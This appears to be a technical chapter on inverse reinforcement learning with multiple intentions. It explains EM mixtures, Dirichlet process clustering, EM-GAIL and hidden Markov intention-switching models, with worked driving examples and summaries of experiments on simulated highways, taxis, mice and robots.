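Suppose there are $K$ intentions. Intention $k$ has cost weights $\theta_k$ and accounts for a share $w_k$ of the demonstrations, so the probability of demonstration $x_i$ is $\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_i)$, where $p_k$ is the maximum-entropy model with weights $\theta_k$. The log-likelihood contains the logarithm of this sum, which ties all the costs together. EM works with a lower bound that separates them. For any non-negative numbers $\gamma_{ik}$ that add up to one over $k$,

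$$\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_k \gamma_{ik}\log\frac{w_k\,p_k(x_i)}{\gamma_{ik}}$$

The E step chooses the $\gamma_{ik}$ that make the two sides equal at the current parameters:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k\,p_k(x_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x_i)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, and $\gamma_{ik}$ is the responsibility, the estimated probability that demonstration $i$ came from intention $k$.

The M step holds the responsibilities fixed and maximizes the right-hand side, which now splits into separate problems:

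$$w_k = \frac1n\sum_i\gamma_{ik}, \qquad \theta_k = \arg\max_\theta\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\log p_\theta(x_i)$$

The M-step sets each intention's new share to its average responsibility. It then fits $\theta_k$ by ordinary inverse optimal control, with demonstration $i$ weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. Under the maximum-entropy model, the fit stops when the model's feature expectation equals the responsibility-weighted average of the demonstrated features. Each fit therefore still averages over demonstrations, but mostly over those that seem to share an intention.

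The E step closes the gap between the likelihood and the bound, and the M step raises the bound, so a full round never lowers the likelihood. The algorithm may still converge to a local maximum.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a slightly different model for each intention. They assume a person picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q$ is roughly the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose the best action. The probability of a demonstration is the product of its action probabilities. The EM derivation is unchanged.

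### One round on the four drivers

Take the speeds 19, 21, 29 and 31 again, and start with poor guesses: one intention has a target of 22 and the other a target of 27. Give them equal shares and hold both standard deviations at 3, which makes each cost $(v-t)^2/18$ for a target $t$. The E step produces these responsibilities:

| Speed | Intention starting at 22 | Intention starting at 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
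| 19 | 0.955 | 0.045 |
| 21 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 29 | 0.076 | 0.924 |
| 31 | 0.026 | 0.974 |

With the spread fixed, the M step sets each target to the weighted average of the speeds. The lower target moves to 20.5 and the upper one to 29.2, and the shares become 48% and 52%. After a second round, the targets settle at 20.1 and 29.9. They are slightly closer together than 20 and 30 because, with a spread of 3, each driver still belongs very slightly to the wrong intention.

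If the M step also refits the spreads, they shrink to about 1, and the costs match those we would get by fitting each pair separately. (Free spreads carry a risk of their own. An intention that lands exactly on one driver can shrink its spread towards zero and raise the likelihood without limit, so in practice the spread needs a floor.)

The fit finds two separate targets only if the assumed spread is below the standard deviation of the pooled data, about 5.1. If we had held it at 6 instead of 3, both targets would have converged to 25, because one intention is enough to explain these speeds if people are assumed to be that erratic. The parameter $\beta$ plays the same role in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' model. They set it to 0.5, and Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, object that it needs careful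 tuning.

### Puddles and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert, who always avoided the puddles, supplied five trajectories, and another, who ignored them, supplied seven. The researchers set $K$ to 5 so that the algorithm had more clusters than experts. After ten rounds it had produced two distinct policies and three duplicates, and it had sorted all twelve trajectories sensibly. One path by the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and after the first round the algorithm gave it a 30% chance of belonging to the one who avoided them. That seems the right way to treat an ambiguous demonstration, although twelve trajectories on 25 squares are a weak test.

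Their harder task was a simulated highway with three lanes, a strip of off-road ground on each side and other cars in the way. A person drove in four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Off-road ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Avoids | Avoids |
| Student | Avoids | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits | Avoids |
| Nasty | Hits | Doesn't mind |

With $K$ set to 6, EM grouped the recordings. The learner was then given a new recording in the Student style and had to drive well by that style's standard. It did better than a learner that used only the new recording and one that pooled all the recordings as if from a single expert. Pooling is particularly harmful here because half the styles seek collisions and half avoid them. If the styles are equally common, the pooled data contain little sign that drivers care about collisions, even though all of them do.

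*Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), a dissertation by the 2011 paper's first author, reports a rerun with three recordings of each style and $K$ set to 5. The rerun compares seven ways of doing the M step. The table shows the value each learner lost by the Student's standard, averaged over ten runs.

| Learner | Value lost |
| --- | --- |
| EM with maximum-likelihood fits | 0.32 |
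| EM with maximum-entropy fits | 0.44 |
| EM with the best of five other fitting methods | 1.37 |
| All recordings pooled as one expert | 1.45 |
| EM with the remaining four methods | 1.50 to 1.78 |

Four of the seven clustered versions did no better than pooling, and three of those were clearly worse. The two that did well both maximize a likelihood, as the derivation requires. The other five pursue different objectives, such as matching or beating the expert's average features, so their M step is not guaranteed to raise the bound. Repeating the comparison with several real drivers would be useful, because one person acting out four deliberately opposed styles probably produces cleaner clusters than a group of ordinary drivers would.

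### Continuous control

These experiments use a handful of discrete actions, so a program can compute the probability of every demonstration. For continuous movement, the natural substitute for $p_k$ is Levine and Koltun's Laplace likelihood. Let $g_{ik}$ and $H_{ik}$ be the slope and curvature of intention $k$'s reward at demonstration $i$. The E step becomes

$$\gamma_{ik} \propto w_k\,|-H_{ik}|^{1/2}\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\,g_{ik}^\top H_{ik}^{-1}g_{ik}\big)$$

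and the M step maximizes the sum of the local log-likelihoods, each multiplied by its responsibility. A demonstration therefore goes to the intention whose reward has a sharp peak closest to it. For the four drivers the approximation is exact, so EM behaves as it did above.

With more than one route, the responsibilities can go badly wrong. Suppose people pass a table at offsets of about $-1$ or $+1$, and use the two-peaked reward from before, $-12.5(y^2-1)^2 + by$. One intention has $b=0$ and doesn't mind which side it takes. The other has $b=3$ and prefers the right so strongly that it passes on the left only about 3 times in 1,000. The two are equally common. Here is the responsibility of the intention that prefers the right:

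| Observed walk | Exact likelihood | Laplace likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, at $-1$ | 0.5% | 49% |
| Right, at $+1$ | 67% | 49% |

The Laplace likelihood leaves out the probability of taking the route at all, which here is nearly all the evidence about a person's intention. The local shape of the reward is almost the same on both sides under both intentions, so the E step cannot tell the two intentions apart. The M step would then fit a preference for the right partly to people who went left.

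Leaving out the route probability matters less when people differ in how they travel along a route, for instance in speed or in the distance they keep from the furniture, because the local likelihood measures those differences directly. When the choice of route also indicates what somebody wants, the responsibility should include the route probability, which Kretzschmar and colleagues' model of route choice could supply. With a separate set of route weights for each intention, the responsibility becomes proportional to $w_k\,P_k(\psi_i)\,p_k(x_i\mid\psi_i)$, where $\psi_i$ is the homotopy class of the demonstration.

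In the continuous version, the local likelihood is undefined when a demonstration lies in a valley of the reward. This happens more often with several rewards, because a good demonstration of one intention may well lie in a valley of another's reward. Treating the likelihood as zero there would prevent the demonstration from being assigned to that intention, perhaps only because the early estimate of its reward was poor. Levine and Koltun's trick of temporarily adding curvature would help, but every intention would need the same amount, since otherwise the responsibilities would partly reflect the added curvature.

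Long demonstrations also make EM's early assignments overconfident. If one intention fits each of 60 steps better by 0.1 in log-likelihood, the odds in its favour reach $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. The responsibilities are then close to 0 or 1 from the first round, when the costs are still guesses, and later rounds are unlikely to reassign demonstrations to other intentions.

### Learning without a simulator

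Ramponi and colleagues avoid both the Laplace approximation and repeated planning. Their method first fits a policy to each person's recordings by behavioural cloning. If that policy is optimal for the person's reward, small changes to its parameters $\phi$ should not alter its expected reward, to first order. For a reward with weights $\omega$ that are linear in the features, this condition is

$$J\omega = 0$$

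where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the policy's feature expectations with respect to $\phi$. The recordings give only a noisy estimate of $J$, so there may be no $\omega$ that satisfies the condition exactly. They model the error in the estimate as Gaussian and score each $\omega$ by how far the estimate would have to move for the condition to hold, measured relative to its uncertainty. This score serves as the likelihood in EM. The method needs no model of the environment, but it does need to know who made each recording.

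They tested the method on a continuous version of the puddle world. Some simulated agents went straight through the puddles. Three others avoided them, one by first going up, one by first going down and one by choosing at random. The method correctly grouped these three together, since they share a reward and differ only in strategy. It also clustered the agents more accurately than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, which had to run on discretized actions. It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, while theirs took 61 to 93.

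Grouping the agents also improved the recovered rewards. The method could not recover the right weights using only the agent that went up, but it could using the agents that went up and down together. One route may not reveal enough about what its user is avoiding. However, if one person uses several routes and the cloned policy is a single Gaussian, the policy may average those routes before EM begins.

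Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts, to infer why people retweet. With $K$ set to 3, it divided the accounts into groups of four, six and four. One group of four put most of its weight on popular posts and contained a bot, a company and two HR managers. The grouping is plausible, but nobody knows the accounts' true intentions, and the model relied on a guess that each user sees 1% of the tweets available to them.

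In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017), Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu used EM with maximum-entropy likelihoods on simulated robot cars. Hand-written controllers, not people, produced 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives. They divided the road into cells one car long and one lane wide, and used a version of EM that can add clusters as it runs. They expected two clusters and got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two large ones matched the evasive and aggressive styles. They attribute the other ten drives to inconsistent behaviour by the controllers and count separating them as an advantage of the method. They may be right, but the same method could also set aside drives that reflect a rare intention. They also say that dividing the road into cells is enough to tell driving styles apart but doesn't recover the reward behind the continuous movement, and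 they suggest continuous inverse optimal control as the next step.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes a more recent version that handles richer observations. It learns entirely from stored recordings with 142 continuous features, although the actions are still discrete. The demonstrators were 53 students using a probability tutor, selected from 128 because they had learned well. Before each problem, they chose whether to solve it alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution.

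| Test | One policy for everyone | EM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-validation on all 53 students | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Train on 24 students, predict 29 from a later year | 66.9% | 74.5% |

The figures are the share of choices each method predicted correctly. The gain on the later students suggests that the groups were not specific to one class. But assigning a new student to a group in the mixture requires some of that student's choices, and if those choices are also scored, the comparison overstates the mixture's advantage.

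The results were less consistent on three sets of hospital records about preventing septic shock. EM did better on all four measures in one set, but in each of the others it did better on two and worse on two. Islam's method also fits a policy to each group without an explicit cost, so its groups may equally reflect different strategies or different intentions.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) applies EM to recordings of robot manipulation. It computes a responsibility for every step, which allows the inferred intention to change partway through a demonstration.

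### Where the algorithm starts

If two intentions start with identical costs and shares, they stay identical. Each intention has a responsibility of one half for every driver, so both M steps solve the same problem and return the single averaged cost, with a target of 25. Random starting values avoid this exact tie, but Rajasekaran and colleagues found that even with the correct $K$ of 2, EM often put every demonstration into one cluster and learned one averaged reward for both driving styles.

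Snoswell and colleagues' method, LiMIIRL, starts EM from a rough clustering instead. It computes each demonstration's feature vector and groups these vectors with a standard algorithm such as $k$-means. The size of each group gives the starting share $w_k$. For the starting cost weights, the method either fits a single cost to each group or, to save computation, uses the group's average features directly as reward weights. EM then continues as usual.

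This start would split the four drivers into their pairs at once, and would keep people who pass a table on mirror-image paths together.

Snoswell and colleagues tested the warm start on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, each with three kinds of terrain and one intention for each kind. The clustering error in the table is 0 when the learned groups match the true ones. The value lost compares the learned rewards with the true ones under the best possible pairing.

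| Start | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood on new data | Clustering error | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters, with a cost fitted to each | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, with average features | 5.1 | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| True labels given | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The fitted start did about as well as a learner that knew the true labels, and it needed a fifth as many rounds as a random start. The random starts scored only 2% worse than the fitted start on likelihood, well within the margin of error, but lost nearly twice as much value. The usual way to avoid local maxima is to run EM many times and keep the most likely result, but these figures suggest that this may not be a dependable way to find the right costs.

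On sets of 1,000 taxi journeys in Porto, the fitted start cut training from 198 minutes to 68 but did not improve the likelihood, and the rewards were similar whichever start the researchers used. The shortcut with average features was slower than a random start, which they attributed to the drivers' features overlapping too much for the initial clusters to be very meaningful. In every case, 85% to 90% of drivers preferred fast roads, so there may not have been much difference between drivers to separate.

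LiMIIRL proves that if the intentions form well-separated clusters, the initial responsibilities will barely change in the next round of EM. This means that the start is close to a point where EM would stop, but it does not guarantee that the costs there are the true ones.

Mone and colleagues separate clustering from cost fitting. Their method, CoMI-IRL, trains a neural network to represent whole trajectories, groups similar ones, and then fits a reward to each group once. They argue that when the two tasks depend on each other, a failure in one spreads to the other, making it hard to tell whether the algorithm grouped people badly or inferred the wrong rewards. This is a fair criticism of EM, but the dependence also lets EM correct a bad grouping. Ramponi and colleagues' agents that went up and down around the puddles behave differently but have the same reward, so only their rewards give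 a basis for grouping them together.

### Acting for a new driver

Once EM has fitted the costs, we may want to drive for somebody who wasn't in the data. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to whatever the learner has seen of this person, which gives a probability $\pi_k$ for each intention. They then choose the behaviour with the lowest expected cost (they write in rewards). Since expectations add up,

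$$\min_x\sum_k\pi_k\,\mathrm{cost}_k(x)$$

is the same as planning with one averaged cost. If the new driver is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, the average is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{(v-20)^2}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(v-30)^2}{2} = \frac{(v-25)^2}{2}+12.5$$

and the best speed is 25.

Even after separating the intentions, we end up with 25, a speed that nobody chose, but it is now a deliberate compromise. Driving at 25 has an expected cost of 12.5. Driving at 20 or 30 has a cost of 0 if the guess is right and 50 if it is wrong, for an expected cost of 25. Driving at 25 is therefore the better choice if we have to pick one speed and can't ask which is intended.

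The averaged cost has the same target as the single cost fitted to all four drivers, but it keeps each group's actual steepness. When the skidding cost is added for a wet road, the averaged cost gives a best speed of 20, compared with 15.4 for the single fitted cost. The best speed also changes with evidence about the new driver. If the driver is 90% likely to be cautious, the best speed on a dry road is 21.

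Averaging costs is also much safer than averaging trajectories. Suppose one person likes to pass a table at an offset of $-1$ and another at $+1$, with costs of $(x+1)^2/2$ and $(x-1)^2/2$, and both add a cost of 100 for hitting the table, which spans $-0.6$ to $0.6$. Averaging their paths gives 0, the middle of the table. Averaging their costs gives $(x^2+1)/2$, plus 100 wherever the table is. This is 100.5 at the centre and 0.68 just outside either edge, so the planner goes around the table, but passes rather close to it. In general, if every cost is at least 100 at some point, any weighted average of them is also at least 100 there, and the planner will avoid that point as long as it can find a lower-cost alternative.

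This protection works only if all the learned costs penalize the same behavior. If the highway learner assigns equal probability to a new driver being Safe or Demolition, the collision penalty in one cost and the collision reward in the other may cancel out, giving collisions no weight in planning. A fixed collision penalty, separate from the learned costs, would prevent this.

Minimizing the averaged cost does not always produce a compromise. Suppose each passenger is satisfied at any speed within 2 of their target and equally unhappy at every other speed. Then 25 satisfies nobody, while 20 and 30 each have an even chance of satisfying the passenger. The averaged cost is lowest around 20 and 30, so the planner picks one of them.

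### Comparing costs between people

Averaging assumes that one unit of cost means the same for each intention, but inverse optimal control gives little reason to believe this. In the maximum-entropy model, the more consistently people act, the larger their fitted cost. If the standard deviation of the cautious drivers' speeds were 2 instead of 1, their fitted cost would be $(v-20)^2/8$, and the best compromise would move from 25 to 28. Their preference would count for less because their speed varies more. That variation might mean they care less about their speed, but it could just as well come from a worn accelerator pedal.

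Committing to the most likely intention avoids this comparison because it requires only the probabilities $\pi_k$. It also produces behaviour that at least one kind of driver would recognize as normal, which may help other road users predict it. When the evidence is strong, committing adds little expected cost. For a driver who is 90% likely to be cautious, committing to 20 has an expected cost of 5, against 4.5 for the compromise at 21.

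Committing to the most likely cost can go wrong if EM has produced copies of the same intention, as it did on the puddle grid. Suppose three copies of the cautious cost have probabilities of 20% each and a single hurried cost has 40%. The hurried cost is the most likely component, but the driver has a 60% chance of being cautious. Averaging accounts for this because it adds the copies together. A learner that commits to one cost should merge near-identical costs first.

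Often the best option is to learn more about the driver's intention. In the even case, knowing it would reduce the expected cost from 12.5 to zero, so a question is worth asking if it adds less than 12.5 to the passenger's cost. Watching the driver also works. With spreads of 1, a single stretch driven at 23 makes the cautious intention hundreds of millions of times more likely than the hurried one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' planner doesn't account for the value of learning more, because it chooses its behaviour as if the probabilities will never change. If the passenger can object along the way, starting at 25 and adjusting is better than holding 25 for the whole trip.

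Bayes' rule can also assign a high probability to the wrong intention, because it only compares the intentions that EM has fitted. Somebody who drives at 25 every day gets a probability of one half for each intention, the same as somebody the learner has never seen. But a speed of 25 is extremely improbable under either cost, so this driver most likely has a third intention, which the averaged cost happens to suit. For a driver who always does 40, the learner would wrongly assign almost all the probability to the intention of doing 30. Checking the total probability of the new recording under the mixture, as well as the probability of each intention, would reveal both cases.

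## Unknown numbers of intentions, shared behaviour and changes of intention

When EM uses two intentions, neither may be a good match for someone who always drives at 40. Increasing the number of intentions, $K$, would help, but we rarely know how many kinds of driver to expect. A mixture can instead add an intention whenever the existing ones fit a recording poorly.

### Letting the data open new clusters

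The usual tool for this is a Dirichlet process prior. Suppose we have sorted all but one of $M$ demonstrations into clusters, each with its own cost. Before we look at the behaviour in the remaining one, the prior gives it these probabilities:

$$P(\text{join cluster } k) = \frac{n_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{open a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of demonstrations already in cluster $k$, and the concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how likely a new cluster is. We then multiply each probability by the likelihood of the demonstration under that cluster's cost function. A new cluster has no cost function yet, so we average the likelihood over cost functions drawn from a prior.

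The four drivers are sorted into two pairs, with targets of 20 and 30 and a spread of 1. If $\alpha$ is 1 and new targets come from a Gaussian centred on 25 with a standard deviation of 10, a fifth driver who does 32 joins the hurried pair with probability 78% and opens a new cluster with probability 22%. A driver who does 40 almost certainly opens a new one.

Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowers the 22% to 3%. Widening the prior on targets to a standard deviation of 100 lowers it to 4%, because a wider prior gives less probability to any particular speed. The number of clusters therefore also depends on our assumptions about costs.

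*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, by Choi and Kim, applied this prior to inverse optimal control. Averaging over every possible cost function takes too much computation, so they sample. For each demonstration, the algorithm proposes a cluster from the prior, drawing a random cost function if the cluster is new. It always accepts the move if the demonstration becomes more likely, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. It then adjusts each cluster's cost function with a Langevin step and repeats.

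They tested it on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. Two drove fast and avoided collisions but preferred different lanes, and the third drove more slowly and hit other cars. Each supplied three recordings. The table shows averages over ten datasets.

| Method | Clusters found | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EM, at most 3 clusters | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most 6 clusters | 3.1 | 0.89 |
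| Dirichlet process | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| A separate cost for every recording | – | 0.52 |

The Dirichlet process came close to the true number of intentions. EM did much worse when its maximum number of clusters equalled the true number than when the maximum was twice as high, probably because spare clusters give it more chances to find each intention. Fitting a separate cost function to each of the nine recordings also worked far better than grouping together drivers with different intentions.

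Given three games of the video game *Mario Bros* from each of four players, the method found five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's games between two clusters. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's misplaced game as an error. The cost functions for the enemy killer's two clusters differed mainly in how strongly they penalized coins, and play based on them collected almost the same number of coins, 7.6 and 7.9 on average.

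The prior also helps with a new person, because it gives a probability of $\alpha/(\alpha+M)$ to a cost that nobody in the data had. The model therefore no longer has to assign the driver who does 40 to a known intention.

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, object that Choi and Kim's likelihood multiplies the probabilities of individual actions, so it depends on how many choices a route contains. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated this fault with forking roads. Arora and colleagues' alternative keeps the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories within each cluster and adds a term that minimizes the entropy of the clusters' shares. This term favours fewer clusters, since two equal clusters have an entropy of 0.69 and a single cluster has an entropy of zero.

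The task was based on a visit to a farm where workers sorted onions in two ways. Some picked up and inspected individual onions, while others rolled them about to check more of them quickly but less accurately. The demonstrations came from a simulated robot arm programmed to do both. The method found two clusters in most runs but only one in a few. With the learned costs, the robot removed 3 of 12 blemished onions by inspecting and 6 by rolling, compared with 4 and 8 for the demonstrator. Choi and Kim's method removed 2 and 5. These counts are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

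Both methods use costs that are linear in the features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network instead. All intentions share its first layers and each has its own final layer, so each new cluster adds few parameters. On grid worlds with one to six true intentions, fixing $K$ at 2 or 5 made imitation worse when that number was wrong, and the adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number.

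However, the number of intentions it found rose with $\alpha$. With three true intentions, imitation was best when $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 1. Bighashdel and colleagues could identify this range because they knew the true rewards, but someone with real recordings would have to choose $\alpha$ another way. The expected number of clusters under the prior, before any behaviour is taken into account, also grows with the dataset. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about 4.5 for 48 demonstrations and 7.5 for 1,000.

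Mone and colleagues avoid this parameter by linking each demonstration to its nearest neighbours in a learned representation. If the links form disconnected groups, each group is a cluster. If all the demonstrations are connected, the algorithm looks for densely linked groups and picks the settings at which they are most stable. It therefore counts distinct behaviours, which can outnumber the intentions.

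### Behaviour that several intentions share

Three people driving to different exits of the same motorway behave identically until the first exit. A complete recording of each drive shows where the driver was going. But many methods for continuous control learn from individual pairs of states and actions, and a pair from the shared stretch fits all three intentions equally well, so each intention should have a responsibility of one third for it. Assigning the whole stretch to one intention would leave the other two with no examples of how to reach their exits.

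*Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) shows that two existing methods, InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, have trouble with stretches of behaviour that several intentions share. Both methods reward a policy for resembling the demonstrations and add a bonus of $\lambda \log P(k\mid s,a)$, where $P$ is the probability that a classifier assigns to the policy's intention $k$. On a stretch shared by $m$ intentions, $P$ can be no better than $1/m$, so perfect imitation earns $\lambda\log m$ less there than on an unshared stretch. If drivers heading for three destinations share a stretch, the loss is $1.10\lambda$, and a policy might recover some of it by driving in a way that reveals its destination, even if no demonstrator did so.

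Their own method, EM-GAIL, is a form of clustering. It trains a separate discriminator for each intention to tell that intention's demonstrations from the policy's imitations. The reward depends only on how good the imitation is, so intentions can share behaviour without penalty once training has converged. The discriminators also remove the need to compute $Z$.

EM-GAIL estimates responsibilities by training a classifier on behaviour from its own policies, where the intention is known, and then applying it to the demonstrations. The table gives the share of state-action pairs that each method assigned to the right intention on simulated robots with continuous states and actions.

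| Task | Intentions | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL/IntentionGAIL | EM-GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 3 | 68.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Reaching arm | 2 | 88.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Reaching arm | 3 | 62.8% | 72.0% | 97.1% |
| Reaching arm | 4 | 52.6% | 52.4% | 96.8% |

The improvement is large, but these tasks contain little truly shared behaviour. Any classifier must give identical pairs the same label, so if four equally common intentions share a pair, it labels that pair correctly only a quarter of the time. Since the accuracy is 96.8%, at most about 4% of the arm's pairs can be shared in this way. The other pairs are intermingled in a way that a neural network can separate but a Gaussian mixture can't.

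A synthetic driving task is closer to the motorway example. Its two destinations lie at the ends of curved paths, and Bighashdel and colleagues could vary how much the paths overlapped. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL worked until the overlap was severe, while EM-GAIL was hardly affected. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, and the researchers gave the algorithm the number of intentions.

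### Intentions that change along the way

A driver may be cautious in town and hurried on the open road. If half the recording is at 20 and half at 30, a mixture model that allows only one intention per demonstration must either average the two or add a third cluster for drivers who do both.

A hidden Markov model allows the intention to change at every step. Let $\Lambda_{jk}$ be the probability of moving from intention $j$ to intention $k$ between one step and the next, and let $e_t(k)$ be the probability of the action at step $t$ under intention $k$. The number of possible sequences of intentions grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the forward-backward algorithm gets the responsibilities from two passes:

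$$F_t(k) = e_t(k)\sum_j F_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{jk}, \qquad B_t(k) = \sum_j \Lambda_{kj}\,e_{t+1}(j)\,B_{t+1}(j)$$

$$\gamma_t(k) = \frac{F_t(k)\,B_t(k)}{\sum_j F_t(j)\,B_t(j)}$$

The forward pass starts from the initial probability of each intention times $e_0(k)$, and the backward pass starts from 1 at the last step. $F_t$ covers the evidence up to step $t$, and $B_t$ covers the evidence after it. Each pass takes about $K^2$ operations per step. The M step then refits each cost, weighting every step by its responsibility, and re-estimates $\Lambda$ from the expected number of switches.

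Suppose the cautious and hurried intentions each persist from one minute to the next with probability 0.95. A driver travels at 20, then at 25.5 for a minute, then at 20 again. The middle speed is 148 times more likely under the hurried intention than under the cautious one. But switching there and back is 361 times less likely than staying cautious throughout, so the model gives the cautious intention a 71% probability for that minute. A full minute at 30 would easily be enough evidence for the model to infer a switch.

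Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the probability of switching between intentions depend on the situation. They tested this on GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis that made the same trip over a network of 193 road segments, with switching dependent on the taxi's speed. The method learned one reward for driving straight to the destination and another for detouring along two particular roads. Drivers following the direct reward rarely switched, while those following the detour reward tended to keep following it at low speed and switch at high speed. EM with one intention per trip learned two versions of the direct reward and did not learn the detour reward.

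Nguyen and colleagues also report a higher likelihood than EM, but they calculate it over all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. EM with fixed intentions is a special case of their model, so when both use all the trips, their model should fit at least as well even if no one changed intention.

Results on animals are stronger because the researchers held out some of the data. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) fitted a Markov chain of intentions to recordings of mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 positions. For mice short of water, the researchers chose two intentions. One led directly to the water and the other back to the entrance, and the first gave way to the second as the recordings went on. Mice with free access to water also had two intentions, which the researchers labelled "exploring"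 and "tired".

On held-out recordings, the method predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which the reward changes smoothly. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the animals switch intentions abruptly. In their simulated test, however, the new method did better even with a single intention, so some of its advantage in the labyrinth may come from how it fits rewards.

In a second experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts. Only one gave water, and the correct side changed once a mouse had learned it. With three intentions, the model separated periods when the mice exploited what they knew and chose correctly 86% of the time from two kinds of less successful behaviour, in which they chose correctly 64% and 56% of the time.

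A Markov chain has no memory beyond the current intention, so it can't represent a mouse that grows more likely to go home the more it has drunk. Sheng and colleagues replace the chain with a recurrent network, which summarizes the recording so far and outputs a probability for each intention. On the labyrinth data, their method's average log-likelihood on held-out recordings was $-0.65$ per step, against $-0.73$ for a method with a short fixed memory, which corresponds to a typical probability of 52% instead of 48% for the move a mouse actually made. But the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so if the score uses the network's output directly, the prediction is partly based on the action being predicted.

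In recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely, the method also found four phases: approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Everyone goes through these stages of the same task, so finding them gives little evidence about whether the operators had different preferences.

### What continuous control would require

EM-GAIL, InfoGAIL, IntentionGAIL and Mone and colleagues' method all ran on continuous states and actions. The other experiments, including those on robot-arm recordings, used finite sets of states because the method stores its rewards in a table. Islam criticises most work on multiple intentions for the same limitation.

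The forward-backward algorithm works unchanged if each intention gives a probability density for the next action. A local quadratic approximation can provide one by turning each cost into a Gaussian over actions at every step. It would have the same faults as the Laplace likelihood, including its failure to account for routes that the demonstrator didn't take. It would also require an assumption about what people expect their future intentions to be. Zhu and colleagues' model computes the value of each action as if the current intention will last forever, which may be harmless for a mouse at a junction but less so for a driver who slows down because a town is coming up.

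A Dirichlet process is harder to adapt. To decide whether to start a new cluster for a demonstration, the sampler draws random cost functions, and under many of them the demonstration will lie in a valley of the reward (a hill of the cost), where the Laplace likelihood is undefined. Drawing the new cost function from near a fit to that demonstration would avoid most valleys, but the acceptance rule would then have to correct for the biased draw.

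### Too many costs

With enough cost functions, a mixture model can treat any noise as a difference in what people want. If we give each of the four drivers a separate cost function, centred on that driver's speed with a spread of 0.1, the four recordings become about eight times more likely per driver than under the two cost functions with spreads of 1. But a new cautious driver's speed of 20 is ten standard deviations from the nearest recorded speed, so the model gives it almost no probability.

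Switching models are even more flexible, since they can fit one odd action as a brief change of intention. The transition matrix discourages this by making each switch improbable, provided that the fitted intentions persist. An ordinary Dirichlet process applied to individual steps does not discourage switching, because it ignores the order of the steps. Zhu and colleagues cite this as a reason such models create redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them. "Sticky" versions make it more probable that an intention continues, but they require considerable computation.

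Held-out likelihood is the most direct check, and it would rule out the four narrow costs at once. It is less decisive when the curve flattens instead of turning down. This happened to Sheng and colleagues, who chose three intentions in the labyrinth partly because the gains levelled off from four. If the same animals or people appear on both sides of the split, a cost that captures one individual's habits will still improve prediction. Holding out whole individuals is a better test of whether several of them share an intention.

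Even a good score doesn't guarantee good costs, as the random starts in Snoswell and colleagues' grid worlds showed.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for extra parameters directly. With $p$ parameters, $n$ observations and a maximized likelihood $L$, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p\log n - 2\log L$$

and lower is better. A table of rewards for 127 positions and four actions has 508 entries. With 119,000 recorded steps, the size of the dataset that Sheng and colleagues used, another intention would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 3,000, or 0.025 per step. For the mice at the spouts, BIC found two and three intentions about equally reasonable, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. They argue that setting $K$ by hand lets researchers choose how fine a distinction they care about. That is sensible for describing behaviour,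 but it means that the number of intentions is partly a choice of the researcher and not only a fact about the mice.

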